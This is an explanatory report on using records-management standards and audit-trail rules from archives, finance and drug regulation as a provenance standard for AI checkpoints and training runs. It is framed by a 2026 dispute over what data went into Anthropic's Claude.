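# Records-management version histories and audit trails as a provenance standard for AI model checkpoints and training runs

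## Records, checkpoints and what a provenance standard must do

Records management is the practice of deciding which information an organisation must keep as evidence of what it did, protecting that information from untracked change, and eventually disposing of it. Hospitals, courts, banks and ministries did this on paper for generations, and since the 1990s they have used software that logs who opened, changed or moved each item. Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models have a related problem. A large model is a file of numbers that a developer computes over weeks or months from enormous amounts of data, usually by way of earlier models, and nobody can tell from the finished numbers which data and models went into them. Records-management rules are one candidate for a standard way to document a model's provenance, or where it came from.

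### A dispute over what went into a model

A dispute in autumn 2026 was partly about a question of this kind. On 23 September, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model Claude had discovered a novel enzyme system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme sits beside an array of DNA repeats, a layout like that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. About 950 copies of Claude searched for 21 hours, by the company's account "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

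Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had studied the same enzymes at the University of Copenhagen, objected. His team had first come across them in 2022 but had not yet published its findings. The team had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it in the process. Mestre feared that Anthropic had used this material to train later versions of the model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a summary of press coverage. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts (saved conversations between customers and the model) and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre said he would stop using Claude anyway, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

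No public evidence settles whether Claude had already encountered a description of the repeats in training. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage et al.), the accompanying technical report published by Anthropic, relies on session transcripts from the search, which show Claude looking directly at the DNA sequences and picking out the odd repeats. The transcripts are good evidence of how the model behaved during the search, but they begin after training ended, so they cannot show whether it had seen such a description before.

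Records could also help with the argument over credit. According to Anthropic's announcement, its scientists contributed only the first prompt and the laboratory work, but the technical report describes a second phase in which the human researchers directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. Bot Mutiny compared the two accounts. A log that named the person or program behind each action would show which work the humans did, so no one would have to choose between the two summaries.

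Even perfect training records could not establish who found the system first. A model with no help from Copenhagen might still have found the repeats, which were in the sequence databases it searched. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that many in his field knew of such systems. Anthropic's statement is also a claim that something did not happen, so a list of training data with no user transcripts on it supports the company only if the list is complete. A sceptic will believe the list only if someone other than Anthropic can check it.

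### How a developer trains a model

To see what such a list would have to cover, it helps to know how a model comes into being. A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the developer sets the weights to random values and then feeds the model text in batches. The model predicts each next word or piece of a word, the software measures how wrong the predictions were, and it shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In its simplest form one step is

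$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the direction in which the error on the current batch grows fastest, and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Developers use more elaborate versions, but the dependence is the same: the weights at any step are the product of the starting weights, every batch so far in the order it came, and the settings in force at each step.

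A checkpoint is a saved state of the model at one moment in training. Developers save checkpoints so they can resume after a crash, compare stages of training and choose which version to build on. The training configuration is the set of choices that govern training, including the data mixture, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds, which are the starting numbers for anything the software decides by chance. A training run is one continuous or resumed process that uses this configuration to produce checkpoints.

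A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, the developer trains an existing checkpoint on a typically much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. The resulting model is also called a fine-tune. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The model has no fixed set of answers to imitate, and it writes much of the training data for this stage during the run.

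User conversations could enter at any of these points. A developer might put them into the pretraining text, pick some as examples for fine-tuning, reuse customers' questions as tasks for reinforcement learning, or build a reward function from customers' ratings. They could also enter indirectly, if the developer trained a newer model on the output of an earlier one that had learned from them. A statement about what Claude learned from therefore has to cover its whole lineage, meaning all the models, data and training steps from which it descends. Checking only the last run would leave most of Mestre's question unanswered.

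### What makes something a record

The first edition of the main international standard on records defined a document as recorded information or an object that people can treat as a unit. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) dropped that definition when it revised the standard, as the marked-up comparison of the two editions in ISO (2016) shows, but the definition still fits everyday use. A shopping list is a document, and so is the fourth draft of a contract. "Record" is a narrower term, which ISO's *Information and documentation — Records management* (2016) defines as "information created, received and maintained as evidence" and as an asset, by an organisation or person with legal obligations or business to carry out. The fourth draft becomes a record when somebody has reason to keep it as proof of what one side offered that day, and from then on nobody should quietly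 change its wording.

A document management system helps people write and share documents, edit them, restore earlier versions and, in most set-ups, delete what they no longer want. A records system captures items as evidence, controls who can access them, logs what anyone does to them and governs when they may be disposed of. Many commercial products do both, so whether an item is managed as a record depends on which rules apply to it, not on how the product is labelled. ISO adds that a records system includes people, policies and assigned responsibilities as well as software. This matters for AI developers because a laboratory could buy excellent logging tools and still have nobody responsible for making sure that every run is recorded.

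The standard fits AI better than its vocabulary of business transactions suggests. ISO allows an organisation to manage any set of information as a record, whatever its structure or form, and explicitly includes collections of data. This wording does not exclude a checkpoint of several hundred gigabytes. ISO also counts a software application as an agent, its term for whoever creates or manages records, if the application routinely carries out records processes. A training program that writes its own log meets this definition.

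ISO counts a record as authoritative evidence only if it has authenticity, reliability, integrity and useability. An authentic record can be proved to be what it purports to be, to come from the person it names, and to date from when it says it does. For example, an employer tests authenticity by calling a university to confirm that it awarded an applicant a particular degree in June 2019.

A record is reliable if its contents give a full and accurate account of what happened. A nurse who charts each dose at the bedside makes a more reliable record than one who fills in the whole week from memory on Friday. For the same reason, ISO asks for records made at the time of the event or soon after, by people with direct knowledge or by the systems that routinely do the work.

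In *ISO 15489*, Higgins (2007) summarises integrity as meaning that the record is complete and unaltered. A bank statement lacks integrity if page three of five is missing, even if the other pages are genuine, or if somebody has changed a figure. Useability means that people can find, retrieve, display and understand the record. Wedding videos on a tape format for which the family no longer has a player are not useable, however carefully the family has stored them.

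A record can have some of these characteristics without the others, and in AI development this would easily happen. Suppose an engineer compiles a list of training datasets six months after the run, from memory and old messages, then signs it and locks it against change. The list is authentic and intact from that day on, but it may still be wrong. Because tamper protection preserves false entries as well as true ones, ISO's rule about timing matters just as much.

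### The standards and their present status

ISO 15489 grew out of a 1996 Australian standard, AS 4390, and first appeared in 2001. The current edition of its first part dates from April 2016. ISO reviews its standards about every five years and confirmed this one on 9 November 2021, according to the catalogue entry for ISO (2016). In November 2026 BSI, the British standards body, still recommended the 2016 edition to organisations working in or with the United Kingdom, so it remains the text to cite. It sets out principles on what records are, what qualities they need and which processes manage them. ISO says it does not intend the document as detailed advice for any particular environment.

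MoReq2010 turns principles of this sort into requirements for software. The DLM Forum, a European association of archives and other bodies concerned with records, published it as a set of modules that specify how a records system must behave, including what it must log, in enough detail for a tester to judge whether a product complies. It aims, among other things, to let a compliant system export its records and their history in a standard format that another compliant system can read. The DLM Forum reasons that organisations replace their technology every three to five years, so a record kept for 75 years will move between systems some 15 to 25 times. AI laboratories change their tools at least as fast as most offices, and a lineage that only one discontinued tracking program can read will be of little use to an investigator.

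The US Department of Defense went further and certified products. Its standard, DoD 5015.02-STD, set requirements for records software, and the Joint Interoperability Test Command (JITC), a military testing organisation, tested vendors' products against them. JITC terminated the test programme with immediate effect, according to its notice *Records Management (RM)*, last updated on 2 July 2025. The department had cancelled the standard and replaced it with DoD Manual 8180.01, "Information Technology Planning for Electronic Records Management". The change also invalidated JITC's existing agreements with its customers, and JITC referred anyone who needed guidance to the records contact in their own part of the department.

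JITC will no longer test products against the old American requirements, which removes the most convenient certifiable standard to borrow for AI models. Developers can still use those requirements as a checklist. ISO 15489 is a poor substitute because its principles are too general for a tester to measure much, so a company that says it follows them is mostly vouching for itself. MoReq2010 comes closer because its modular structure leaves room for a part about checkpoints and training runs, though somebody would have to write that part and somebody else would have to test products against it.

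The loss is perhaps smaller than it looks, because a certificate under the old programme covered only the software. It could not show that a customer had entered every contract into the system, nor would it have shown that a laboratory had entered every training run.

### Two meanings of provenance

Archivists and engineers mean different things by provenance. For an archivist, the provenance of a record is the body that created it and kept it in the course of its work. Under the principle of provenance, which took shape in French and Dutch archives in the nineteenth century, archivists keep the records of one body together, in the order that body gave them, and separate from anyone else's. A reader learns more from a letter about a dam when it is in the ministry's own file, between the engineer's warning and the minister's reply, than when it is alone in a folder marked "dams". More recent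 archival theory relies less on the idea of a single creator and gives weight to the many parties that shape a body of records over time.

In engineering, an object's provenance is how it was made. For a program, that means the source code and the tools that built it. For a model, it means the starting checkpoint, data, code and configuration.

For a file that lists the datasets for one pretraining run, an engineer would ask whether the list matches what the training program read. An archivist would ask which team drew it up, for what purpose, and what records were kept with it, such as a licence request, a privacy review, or a rejected proposal to include user conversations. These records are useful evidence because anyone falsifying the list would have to make it agree with all of them. But archivists keep each organization's records separate, which is a poor fit for models because one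 company's model often descends from another's, so the history the engineer needs to trace spans both companies. A standard for AI needs to cover both meanings of provenance, and neither profession's tools cover both.

### Five tests

A usable provenance standard would let a reader answer five questions about any model.

1. Which exact bytes is this? A product name can cover many different files over a year. A hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file and that changes if any bit of the file changes, ties a record to one checkpoint and no other. In the enzyme dispute, the first thing to establish would be which checkpoint did the searching.

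2. What did the developer make it from? The answer has to name the data, code, settings and starting checkpoint, and then do the same for the starting checkpoint, back to the first random weights. Mestre's worry sits here.

3. Who did and approved what? People start runs, change settings halfway through and decide which data to admit, and increasingly AI agents do some of this as well. The record should distinguish the program that carried out a step from the person who authorised it.

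4. Is anything missing? Every entry in a log can be true while the log as a whole misleads, if somebody left out a run or a dataset. Anthropic's denial depends on this test more than on any other, since no single entry can prove that something never happened.

5. Can someone outside the developer check? Commercial secrecy, privacy law and the sheer size of the files all stand in the way, and a record that only its author can inspect leaves a critic where Mestre was in September, with a statement to believe or disbelieve.

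ISO's four characteristics bear on the first four questions, though unevenly. Integrity, for example, requires each record to be complete, but a set of complete records can still have gaps between them. Records management offers less on the fifth question because it developed around institutions that were already accountable to outside authorities. A court can order a bank to produce its ledgers and a tax inspector can visit to examine them, so records managers could concentrate on keeping the ledgers in order. An outside biologist with a question about a training run has no comparable power to demand its records.

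## How records systems log versions, changes and user actions

Software can keep two histories of the same contract. The version history is the ordered list of its saved states, so it shows what the text was on a given day, such as the price offered in the draft of 3 May. The event history lists actions performed on the contract, such as filing, renaming or destroying it, and the person or program that performed each one. Document management software mainly keeps versions while people are still writing, whereas records systems start once the writing is over and mainly keep events.

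### From working draft to record

Version control works in much the same way in most products. An author who wants to change a contract checks it out. The software gives her a working copy and locks the file, so her colleagues can read the last saved version but cannot save changes. When she checks the file back in, the software stores her text as a new version alongside the old one, records her name, the time and perhaps a comment, and releases the lock.

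Many products number drafts as minor versions, such as 0.1 and 0.2. When the author publishes the text, it becomes version 1.0, a major version, which a wider group can usually see. Further edits produce 1.1 and 1.2 until somebody publishes 2.0. The author decides what counts as major, so a new major number shows that someone thought the text was ready but is a poor guide to how much of it changed. If a colleague restores version 1.0, the software typically saves a copy of it as the newest version and keeps the later drafts in the version history.

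A version history has gaps even when nobody tampers with it. It shows a contract only as it stood at each check-in, so a clause that the author typed and deleted within one session is never recorded. Likewise, a series of checkpoints shows a model only at the steps where the developer saved it. Many systems also let administrators cap the number of versions. Once the cap is reached, the software deletes the oldest version each time someone saves a new one.

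Someone eventually declares one version a record, usually the signed or published one. The Department of Defense's *DoD 5015.2-STD* (2002), an older edition of the American standard that the department has since cancelled, defines the "date filed" as the date and time when a document entered the records software and so became a record. The computer normally sets this date. In the same standard, to "edit" a record means only to change its metadata, which is descriptive data such as its title and dates.

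The DLM Forum's *MoReq2010® Modular Requirements for Records Systems* (2011) is equally strict about locking records. Once a record exists, nobody may alter or replace its content, so an amended contract must enter the system as a new record. Authorised users can still change a record's title and description. A record must also include everything its content depends on, so a saved web page needs its images and style sheets as well as its text.

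Organisations usually delete earlier drafts. The DLM Forum tells them to do so routinely because drafts take up storage, waste the time of staff who have to work out which copy is correct, and may breach privacy rules or prove expensive in a lawsuit. This is sensible advice for policy documents, but a laboratory that followed it would delete most of its intermediate checkpoints, which are often the best evidence of how a model developed. MoReq2010 describes a more useful pattern for processes that run in stages. The system can take a snapshot at each major stage and file the snapshots in order in one folder, so that a later reader can follow the whole process. This is much closer to how developers save checkpoints.

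### What an event contains

In a MoReq2010 system, users perform functions on items, such as creating a record, changing its title or moving it. The system automatically creates an event each time. Records, folders (which MoReq2010 calls aggregations), user accounts, disposal schedules and most other items have event histories. Viewing a record is also a function, so the system can log readers as well as editors.

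Every event has a universally unique identifier, a long code that the software generates so that no other system should produce the same one. Each event also has two timestamps, one for when the action happened and one for when the system created the event. These are usually identical but differ if the event came from another records system. Both must include the time zone, and a system that performs many actions a second should time them to the millisecond or better so that they sort into the right order.

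The event also identifies the function, using a code from a published list so that another vendor's software can interpret it. It identifies the user who performed the function, who may be a person or another program, but omits this field if the records system acted on its own. Users can add a comment to explain a change, and for a few actions they must. For example, a clerk who files an old paper contract can set its date of origin earlier than the date of filing, but must give a reason, and can never set it later.

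When a function changes metadata, the event contains a change entry for each changed value. The entry records which field changed, its previous value and its new value. It has no previous value if the field was empty before, and no new value if someone cleared the field.

One event can belong to several histories. When a clerk moves a contract between folders, the system creates a single event and includes it in the histories of the contract, the old folder and the new folder. The audit trail is a view of all events from all histories in time order. The DLM Forum attaches histories to items so that a record keeps its history when it moves to another system, whereas a single central log would stay behind. For the same reason, someone who wants a second instance of a record has to duplicate it together with its event history. Both instances then count as originals with a shared history up to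 the duplication.

Each event records the account that was used, so whether it identifies a person depends on the organisation's login arrangements, which MoReq2010 leaves open. If three clerks share a password, nobody can tell from the event which of them acted. MoReq2010 does require an organisation to keep the account of anyone who has used the system, even after that person leaves, and to be able to list the groups to which a person belonged on any past date. An investigator can therefore trace a ten-year-old event to its user and work out what that user had permission to do.

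Records systems log failed actions separately from a record's history. If moving a contract fails partway, for example, the system must undo the move completely and write the details to an error log outside the records system. An investigator looking into failures therefore needs both the history and the error log.

### One contract, four events

Suppose a town council signs a contract for school meals in March 2015. Anna Lind scans it and files it as a record. She later gives it a better title, her colleague Tom Reyes moves it to another folder, and seven years on the records manager, Ruth Adeyemi, destroys it. Leaving aside the matching entries for the scanned file itself, the system creates these events:

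| When | Function and user | What changed | Histories that include the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2015, 09:12 | Create record, Lind | The record now exists, with the title "Scan 0412" | Contract; folder "Catering tender" |
| 5 March 2015, 10:40 | Modify metadata, Lind | Title: "Scan 0412" becomes "School catering contract" | Contract |
| 9 June 2015, 15:05 | Add record to folder, Reyes | Parent folder: "Catering tender" becomes "Current contracts" | Contract; both folders |
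| 14 March 2022, 08:30 | Destroy record, Adeyemi | Time of destruction: empty becomes 14 March 2022, 08:30 | Contract |

Someone who reads only the history of the "Catering tender" folder will see that the contract was added in March and moved out in June, but won't see the new title.

Moving the contract may also change how long the organisation keeps it. A record's disposal schedule sets how long it is kept and what happens to it afterwards. The record normally takes this schedule from its class, a category in the organisation's scheme of business activities. Reyes can keep the contract's old class or let it take the class of the new folder. If he chooses the new class, the contract's retention period may lengthen or shorten by years, and the event then also needs change entries for the class and the schedule.

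### What stays after destruction

MoReq2010 distinguishes destroying an item from deleting it. Deletion erases every trace, and users may delete only things that nobody has ever used, such as an empty folder, and never a record. When Adeyemi destroys the contract, the system must ensure that the scan is gone from everywhere it was stored, but it keeps a residual record, an entry showing that the contract once existed. According to the DLM Forum's short official summary, *What is MoReq2010®?*, the residual record is meant to show that the organisation disposed of the item correctly and with the proper authority. If a court had ordered the council to preserve the contract, a disposal hold would have blocked the destruction.

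The residual record need not include the full event history. Under requirement R2.4.20, an authorised user decides for each function whether its events survive the destruction of the item. The DLM Forum gives three reasons for pruning events: old values in change entries might let someone piece the destroyed record together again, events may contain personal information, and they take up space. Suppose the council has chosen to keep events for creation, moves and destruction but not for changes of title. An auditor who opens the residual record in 2023 would find the following:

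| Part of the record | After destruction |
|---|---|
| The scanned contract | Gone |
| Title | Stays or goes, depending on the council's settings for metadata |
| Creation event | Stays |
| Retitling event | Gone, along with the old title |
| Move event | Stays |
| Destruction event | Stays |
| Disposal schedule | Stays, and nobody can change it any more |

The move event would have stayed even if the council had chosen to prune moves. The system prunes an event only when someone destroys the item the user acted on, and it treats this move as an action on the folder "Current contracts", to which Reyes added a record. It therefore can't prune the event until the council empties and closes that folder.

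Requirement R2.4.21 also lets an authorised user remove a single event from a residual record, for instance because a court has ordered it. The user has to give a reason, and the system has to log the removal as a new event that gives the deleted event's type but not its contents. A later reader would learn that someone removed a creation event on a certain day and why, but not who had created the contract. The DLM Forum does not expect this to be routine, and nobody can do it to a record that still exists.

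These rules suit an archive that must delete personal data and still prove that it followed its own procedures, but they are less suited to an inquiry into a model's origins. A residual record of a training dataset would show that the developer once had the dataset and when the developer destroyed it, but not what the dataset contained. Such a record could be enough to contradict a statement that no such dataset existed.

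### Gaps and tampering

Requirement R2.4.13 of MoReq2010 lets an authorised user switch off logging for any function, with a few exceptions, so that trivial events do not clutter the histories. Under R2.4.14, the system must always log changes to these logging settings, removals of events from residual records, and changes to the membership of user groups.

If an administrator switches off logging for title changes at 10:00, renames a record and switches logging back on at 10:05, the audit trail will show both switching events under the administrator's name but not the rename. An auditor can tell from those events that title changes anywhere in the system could have gone unlogged for five minutes, but not whether any did. The switching events belong to the history of the function, not the record, so someone who receives only the record and its own history would see a list that looks complete.

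The change entries can reveal some changes made while logging was off. The previous value in each entry should match the new value in the one before it, and the latest new value should match the current record. If the last logged title of the catering contract is "School catering contract" but the system now displays "Catering 2015", somebody changed it while logging was off. The check misses a change that the administrator reversed before switching logging on again. It also can't detect actions that don't change a value, such as reading a confidential file.

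Someone who bypasses the records system is a harder problem. The DLM Forum requires that only the system set the data in an event and that no user be able to alter it, but this governs only what people can do through the software. A database engineer with direct access to the stored tables could overwrite a row. The fields that MoReq2010 requires for an event include no hash, no signature and no link to the previous event, so the altered row would look like any other. A missing row would not leave a visible gap either, because events have universally unique identifiers, which do not run in sequence as invoice numbers do.

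MoReq2010's event rules do not make the log cryptographically tamper-evident. A vendor can add this, for example by linking each event to the previous one with a hash, and an organisation can store copies of the log where its own engineers cannot reach them. The DLM Forum also does not require a hash in the core data for a record's files. Because people cannot tell two checkpoints apart by reading them, as they usually can with contracts, a version of the standard for AI would have to require hashes.

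### Unalterable storage or an audit trail

American financial regulators have also had to choose between preventing changes to records and logging them. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-4 governs how broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, preserve their records. From 1997, firms that kept these records electronically had to use "write once, read many" (WORM) storage, which nobody could rewrite or erase. The rule's drafters had optical disks in mind, though the SEC later accepted software that blocks overwriting.

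Firms ended up with two sets of records. They worked in live systems that changed with every trade, and they copied snapshots into WORM storage only to satisfy the rule. According to the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), even the agency's own staff typically did not ask for the WORM copies unless they suspected that someone had altered a record, because the live systems were easier to search.

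The SEC therefore added a second option, and firms had to comply with the amended rule from May 2023. A firm can still use WORM storage, or it can keep records in a system that allows changes as long as the system maintains a complete, time-stamped audit trail. In the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms, the trail has four parts:

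1. all modifications and deletions of a record or any part of it;
2. the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes the record;
3. the identity of the individual responsible, if there is one;
4. anything else needed to keep the record authentic and reliable and to recreate the original if someone modifies or deletes it.

The words "if there is one" reflect a comment from the compliance firm National Regulatory Services, which pointed out that the actor is often an automated process. Under the final rule, the trail must include the time of an automated action but need not identify the program. MoReq2010 is stricter because it treats an outside program as a user with its own identifier. The MoReq2010 approach is better for a training run, where programs perform nearly every step.

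Several trade associations asked the SEC to require only "appropriate systems and controls", as the regulator of American futures markets does. The SEC refused because an examiner cannot easily test whether controls are appropriate, whereas anyone can test whether a system produces the original of a modified record. It argued that the audit-trail requirement gives the same level of protection as WORM without prescribing a technology.

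That argument holds only if the trail is hard to alter. WORM storage protects a record directly by preventing overwriting, while an examiner relying on an audit trail has to trust the software that produced it and the people who run it. The rule requires the trail to maintain security and signatures, but the SEC left the method to each firm. A broker-dealer must still produce a record and its trail on request, and a senior executive or an outside party must promise in writing to supply them if the firm fails to.

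The SEC also decided which versions of a record a firm must be able to reproduce. Its first proposal covered "interim iterations" as well as originals. Commenters objected that a system might log who changed what without being able to reproduce every version, and they asked whether drafts counted. The SEC removed the phrase and explained that the audit trail requirement applies to final records, not to drafts that no rule requires a firm to keep. Its example was the blotter, a firm's daily list of trades, deliveries and payments. The underlying data may change all day as trades come in, but the firm needs an audit trail only for the finished list.

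### The audit-trail clause in drug regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates electronic records under Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which took effect in August 1997. It applies to companies that keep electronic records to meet FDA requirements, such as drug manufacturers. Paragraph (e) of section 11.10, eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that independently record the date and time of every entry or action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. Changes to a record must not "obscure previously recorded information." Companies must keep the trail at least as long as the record and let the FDA review and copy it.

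Laboratories had long required corrections on paper to leave the original entry legible. A technician who wrote a pH of 6.8 and then found that it should be 7.1 drew a single line through the first number and signed the correction. Correcting fluid was forbidden. A database that replaces 6.8 with 7.1 and logs only "technician edited result, 14:02" loses the original value, even though it records who made the change and when.

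Gabriel Buta, writing for the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, calls the clause one of the most under-implemented requirements for computer systems in the industry, because many teams think they have met it once they log who changed what and when. He thinks the most important parts of the clause are the word "secure" and the ban on obscuring earlier information.

In its 2003 guidance on *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce the audit-trail clause while it re-examined Part 11, after companies complained of cost and obstacles to new technology. The clause stayed in force and was still in the regulation in June 2026. Companies also had to follow the separate rules for their records, some of which forbid obscuring earlier entries. Where no such rule applied, the FDA recommended that companies assess the risk to decide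 whether to use audit trails, which it thought especially appropriate where users routinely create, modify or delete regulated records. A provenance rule for AI could draw the same complaints about cost, and a regulator that had written one requirement for all logs might end up not enforcing it.

### The recreation test

The SEC's rule tests whether a system can produce the original of a record that somebody has changed or deleted, and the same test works for any log. A list of names and times fails, however complete it is. A system can pass by keeping every state of the record, as a version history does, or by keeping the present state and enough information to undo each change.

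MoReq2010's change entries allow the second method. Let $s_k$ be the metadata of a record after its $k$-th logged change, $f_k$ the field that changed and $p_k$ its previous value. Then

$$s_{k-1} = s_k \ \text{with field } f_k \text{ set back to } p_k$$

and repeating this from the newest change to the oldest recovers the metadata as it was on any earlier date. In 2018 the council could have recovered the title "Scan 0412" in this way. The scan itself needed no undoing, since nobody could have changed it. The method breaks down if logging was off during any of the changes, unless someone can supply the missing values from elsewhere. After the destruction in 2022 the test fails completely, although this would not count against the council under a rule like the SEC's, which requires a firm to preserve a record only for its retention period.

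A developer who overwrites a checkpoint and keeps only its hash would fail the test. If a copy turns up on a forgotten backup, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that it matches the original, but nobody can rebuild several hundred gigabytes of weights from a hash. To pass, the developer would have to keep the old file or be able to repeat the training exactly from an earlier checkpoint.

A change entry for a setting such as the learning rate can pass the test with little storage, because the old value is a single number. An entry for the weights would need at least as much storage as a saved checkpoint, since one training step changes nearly all of them and the entry would have to contain billions of previous values.

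The test covers only material that the organisation treated as a record. A broker-dealer, for example, does not have to recreate a half-finished blotter. Under a rule with the same scope, a developer that counted only its released checkpoint as a record could discard everything else from the run and still pass.

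## What a training run leaves behind and what developers log now

Besides the released model, a training run leaves checkpoints, settings and logs, which most developers treat as working files. Engineers use them to restart after crashes and catch problems early. These files are also the best evidence of how the model was trained, though developers rarely design them for that purpose.

### What a resumable checkpoint contains

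Anyone who wants to use a finished model needs only its weights. Continuing its training takes more, because most developers use update rules that depend on earlier steps as well as on the current batch. Under Adam, for years the usual rule for language models, the software keeps two running averages for each weight. One follows $g_t$ from the basic update rule, which engineers call the gradient, and the other follows its square:

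$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

The update then uses both:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are slightly below 1, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The formula leaves out a small correction that matters mainly early in a run. Engineers call the averages moments and the full set of them the optimizer state. Two copies of a model with the same weights but different moments will diverge from the next training step.

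Exact resumption needs six things, some of which developers usually keep outside the checkpoint file:

| Part | What the software does with it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Computes the model's output | There is no model to resume |
| Optimizer state | Sets the size and direction of each update | The averages start again from zero |
| Position in the data | Finds the next batch | The run repeats or skips examples |
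| Random-number state | Makes the same chance decisions as before | Later chance decisions differ |
| Configuration | Applies the right learning rate, batch size and data mixture | Someone has to reconstruct the settings |
| Code version | Interprets everything above | The same settings may have different effects |

A saved file contains all of this only if the run was set up to save it. NVIDIA's reference configuration for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters (weights), has separate settings for saving the optimizer state and the random-number state, and two more for loading them. An engineer can therefore start a new run from a complete checkpoint but load only the weights. Doing so doesn't change the checkpoint, so only the new run's configuration shows which parts it loaded.

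*Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes an exact resumption. The team was retraining Olmo 3 7B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), on Google's chips when a machine failed. The software returned to the last checkpoint and repeated 127 steps. The logged loss, which measures the model's error, matched the first pass to three decimal places. Matching losses do not strictly prove that the weights were identical, but restarting without the optimizer state or the data position would almost certainly have changed the logged loss.

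The position in the data is harder to recover afterwards than it sounds. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford and publishes its training runs as they happen, changed the batch size twice while training a model with 32 billion parameters. Marin's retrospective on the run gives 8,192 text sequences per batch at the start, 7,680 from step 18,500 and 8,192 again from step 21,010. Each sequence had 4,096 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone who knew only the step number and the original batch size would misplace the run by

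$$2{,}510 \times 512 \times 4{,}096 \approx 5.3 \text{ billion tokens}$$

The gap also appears in Marin's published totals, which are 2.679 trillion tokens for the first 80,000 steps and 2.684 trillion for the next 80,000. The two entries confirm each other, and a provenance record should make this kind of check possible.

### The size of a checkpoint

If a developer stores each weight of a one-trillion-parameter model as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes, the weights alone take up 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB).

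A resumable checkpoint is about seven times as large. Sixteen-bit numbers are too coarse to register very small updates, so training software commonly keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy of the weights and makes a rounded copy for the heavy computing. With Adam's two moments, also at 32 bits, the sum is

$$10^{12} \times (2 + 4 + 4 + 4)\ \text{bytes} = 14\ \text{TB}$$

Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, counts 16 bytes per parameter for a model in memory during training. Two of those bytes hold the gradients, which the software recalculates at every step and need not save. A developer could also leave out the rounded copy, which can be remade from the master copy, and reduce the checkpoint to 12 TB.

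Checkpoint size also depends on the optimizer. Marin's newest model has 535 billion parameters, which would take up about 7.5 TB at 14 bytes each. But according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026), Marin trained most of it with a variant of Muon, a newer update rule that normally keeps one running average instead of two. At 10 bytes per parameter, the checkpoint would be closer to 5.4 TB. These estimates include all 535 billion parameters because the checkpoint has to store them all, even though the model uses only 23 billion for any one token.

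The settings, seeds and code version take up almost no space compared with the weights and optimizer state, which become a retention problem over hundreds of saves. A developer who deletes the optimizer state from an old checkpoint saves terabytes but can no longer continue the run from that point. The deletion removes little evidence about the training data, because nobody can read a list of datasets from the optimizer state or the weights. Losing a configuration file of a few kilobytes may do more damage to the record.

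### What trackers and registries record

Developers log most of the rest with an experiment tracker. Weights & Biases (W&B) is a widely used commercial one, and MLflow, which is open source, works in much the same way. The process in W&B goes roughly as follows:

1. The training script opens a run. W&B gives it an identifier and a start time, and records the user account, the machine, the command and, if the code is in a Git repository, the exact version of the code.
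2. The script hands over the configuration as a list of names and values.
3. During training, the script sends measurements such as the loss, each with its step number.
4. The script can declare a dataset as an input and a checkpoint as an output. W&B computes a checksum for each file, numbers the versions and links them to the run.
5. Someone adds a promising checkpoint to the model registry, a catalogue of models under chosen names. The registry gives it a version number, keeps the link to its run and lets people attach a label such as "production".

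People still have to supply much of the information that explains a training run. According to *Logging & wandb*, the documentation for a small training tool called retrain, users set the project name and can add a team, a group and tags, while the tool automatically sends the loss, average reward, batch size and step time. The run proceeds normally even if users leave the group and tags empty. No tracker can determine why an engineer changed a setting, who approved a dataset or under what licence it came, so the quality of these fields depends on the team's habits.

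retrain also logs samples of the model's work, but keeps only the first 200 characters of each prompt and the first 500 of each answer. For an engineer checking that the model has not started to write nonsense, that is plenty. In reinforcement learning, however, the answers are training data, and a log of their opening lines preserves little of what the model learned from.

The links between datasets and runs have a similar weakness, because W&B can link only what the script declares. If the script opens a folder of text without declaring it, the run's page won't list that folder as an input. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a supplier may also change how it cleans or deduplicates its data without announcing a new version. The change then enters the training set unrecorded, unless the developer's software logged the state of the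 source on the day it collected the data.

By the rules in MoReq2010, a tracker is more like a document management system than a records system. People with the right permissions can later edit a run's settings or delete the run. That suits researchers, who start many runs by mistake, but an outsider relying on the tracker couldn't be sure that the list of runs is complete.

### Public logs from OPT-175B to Marin

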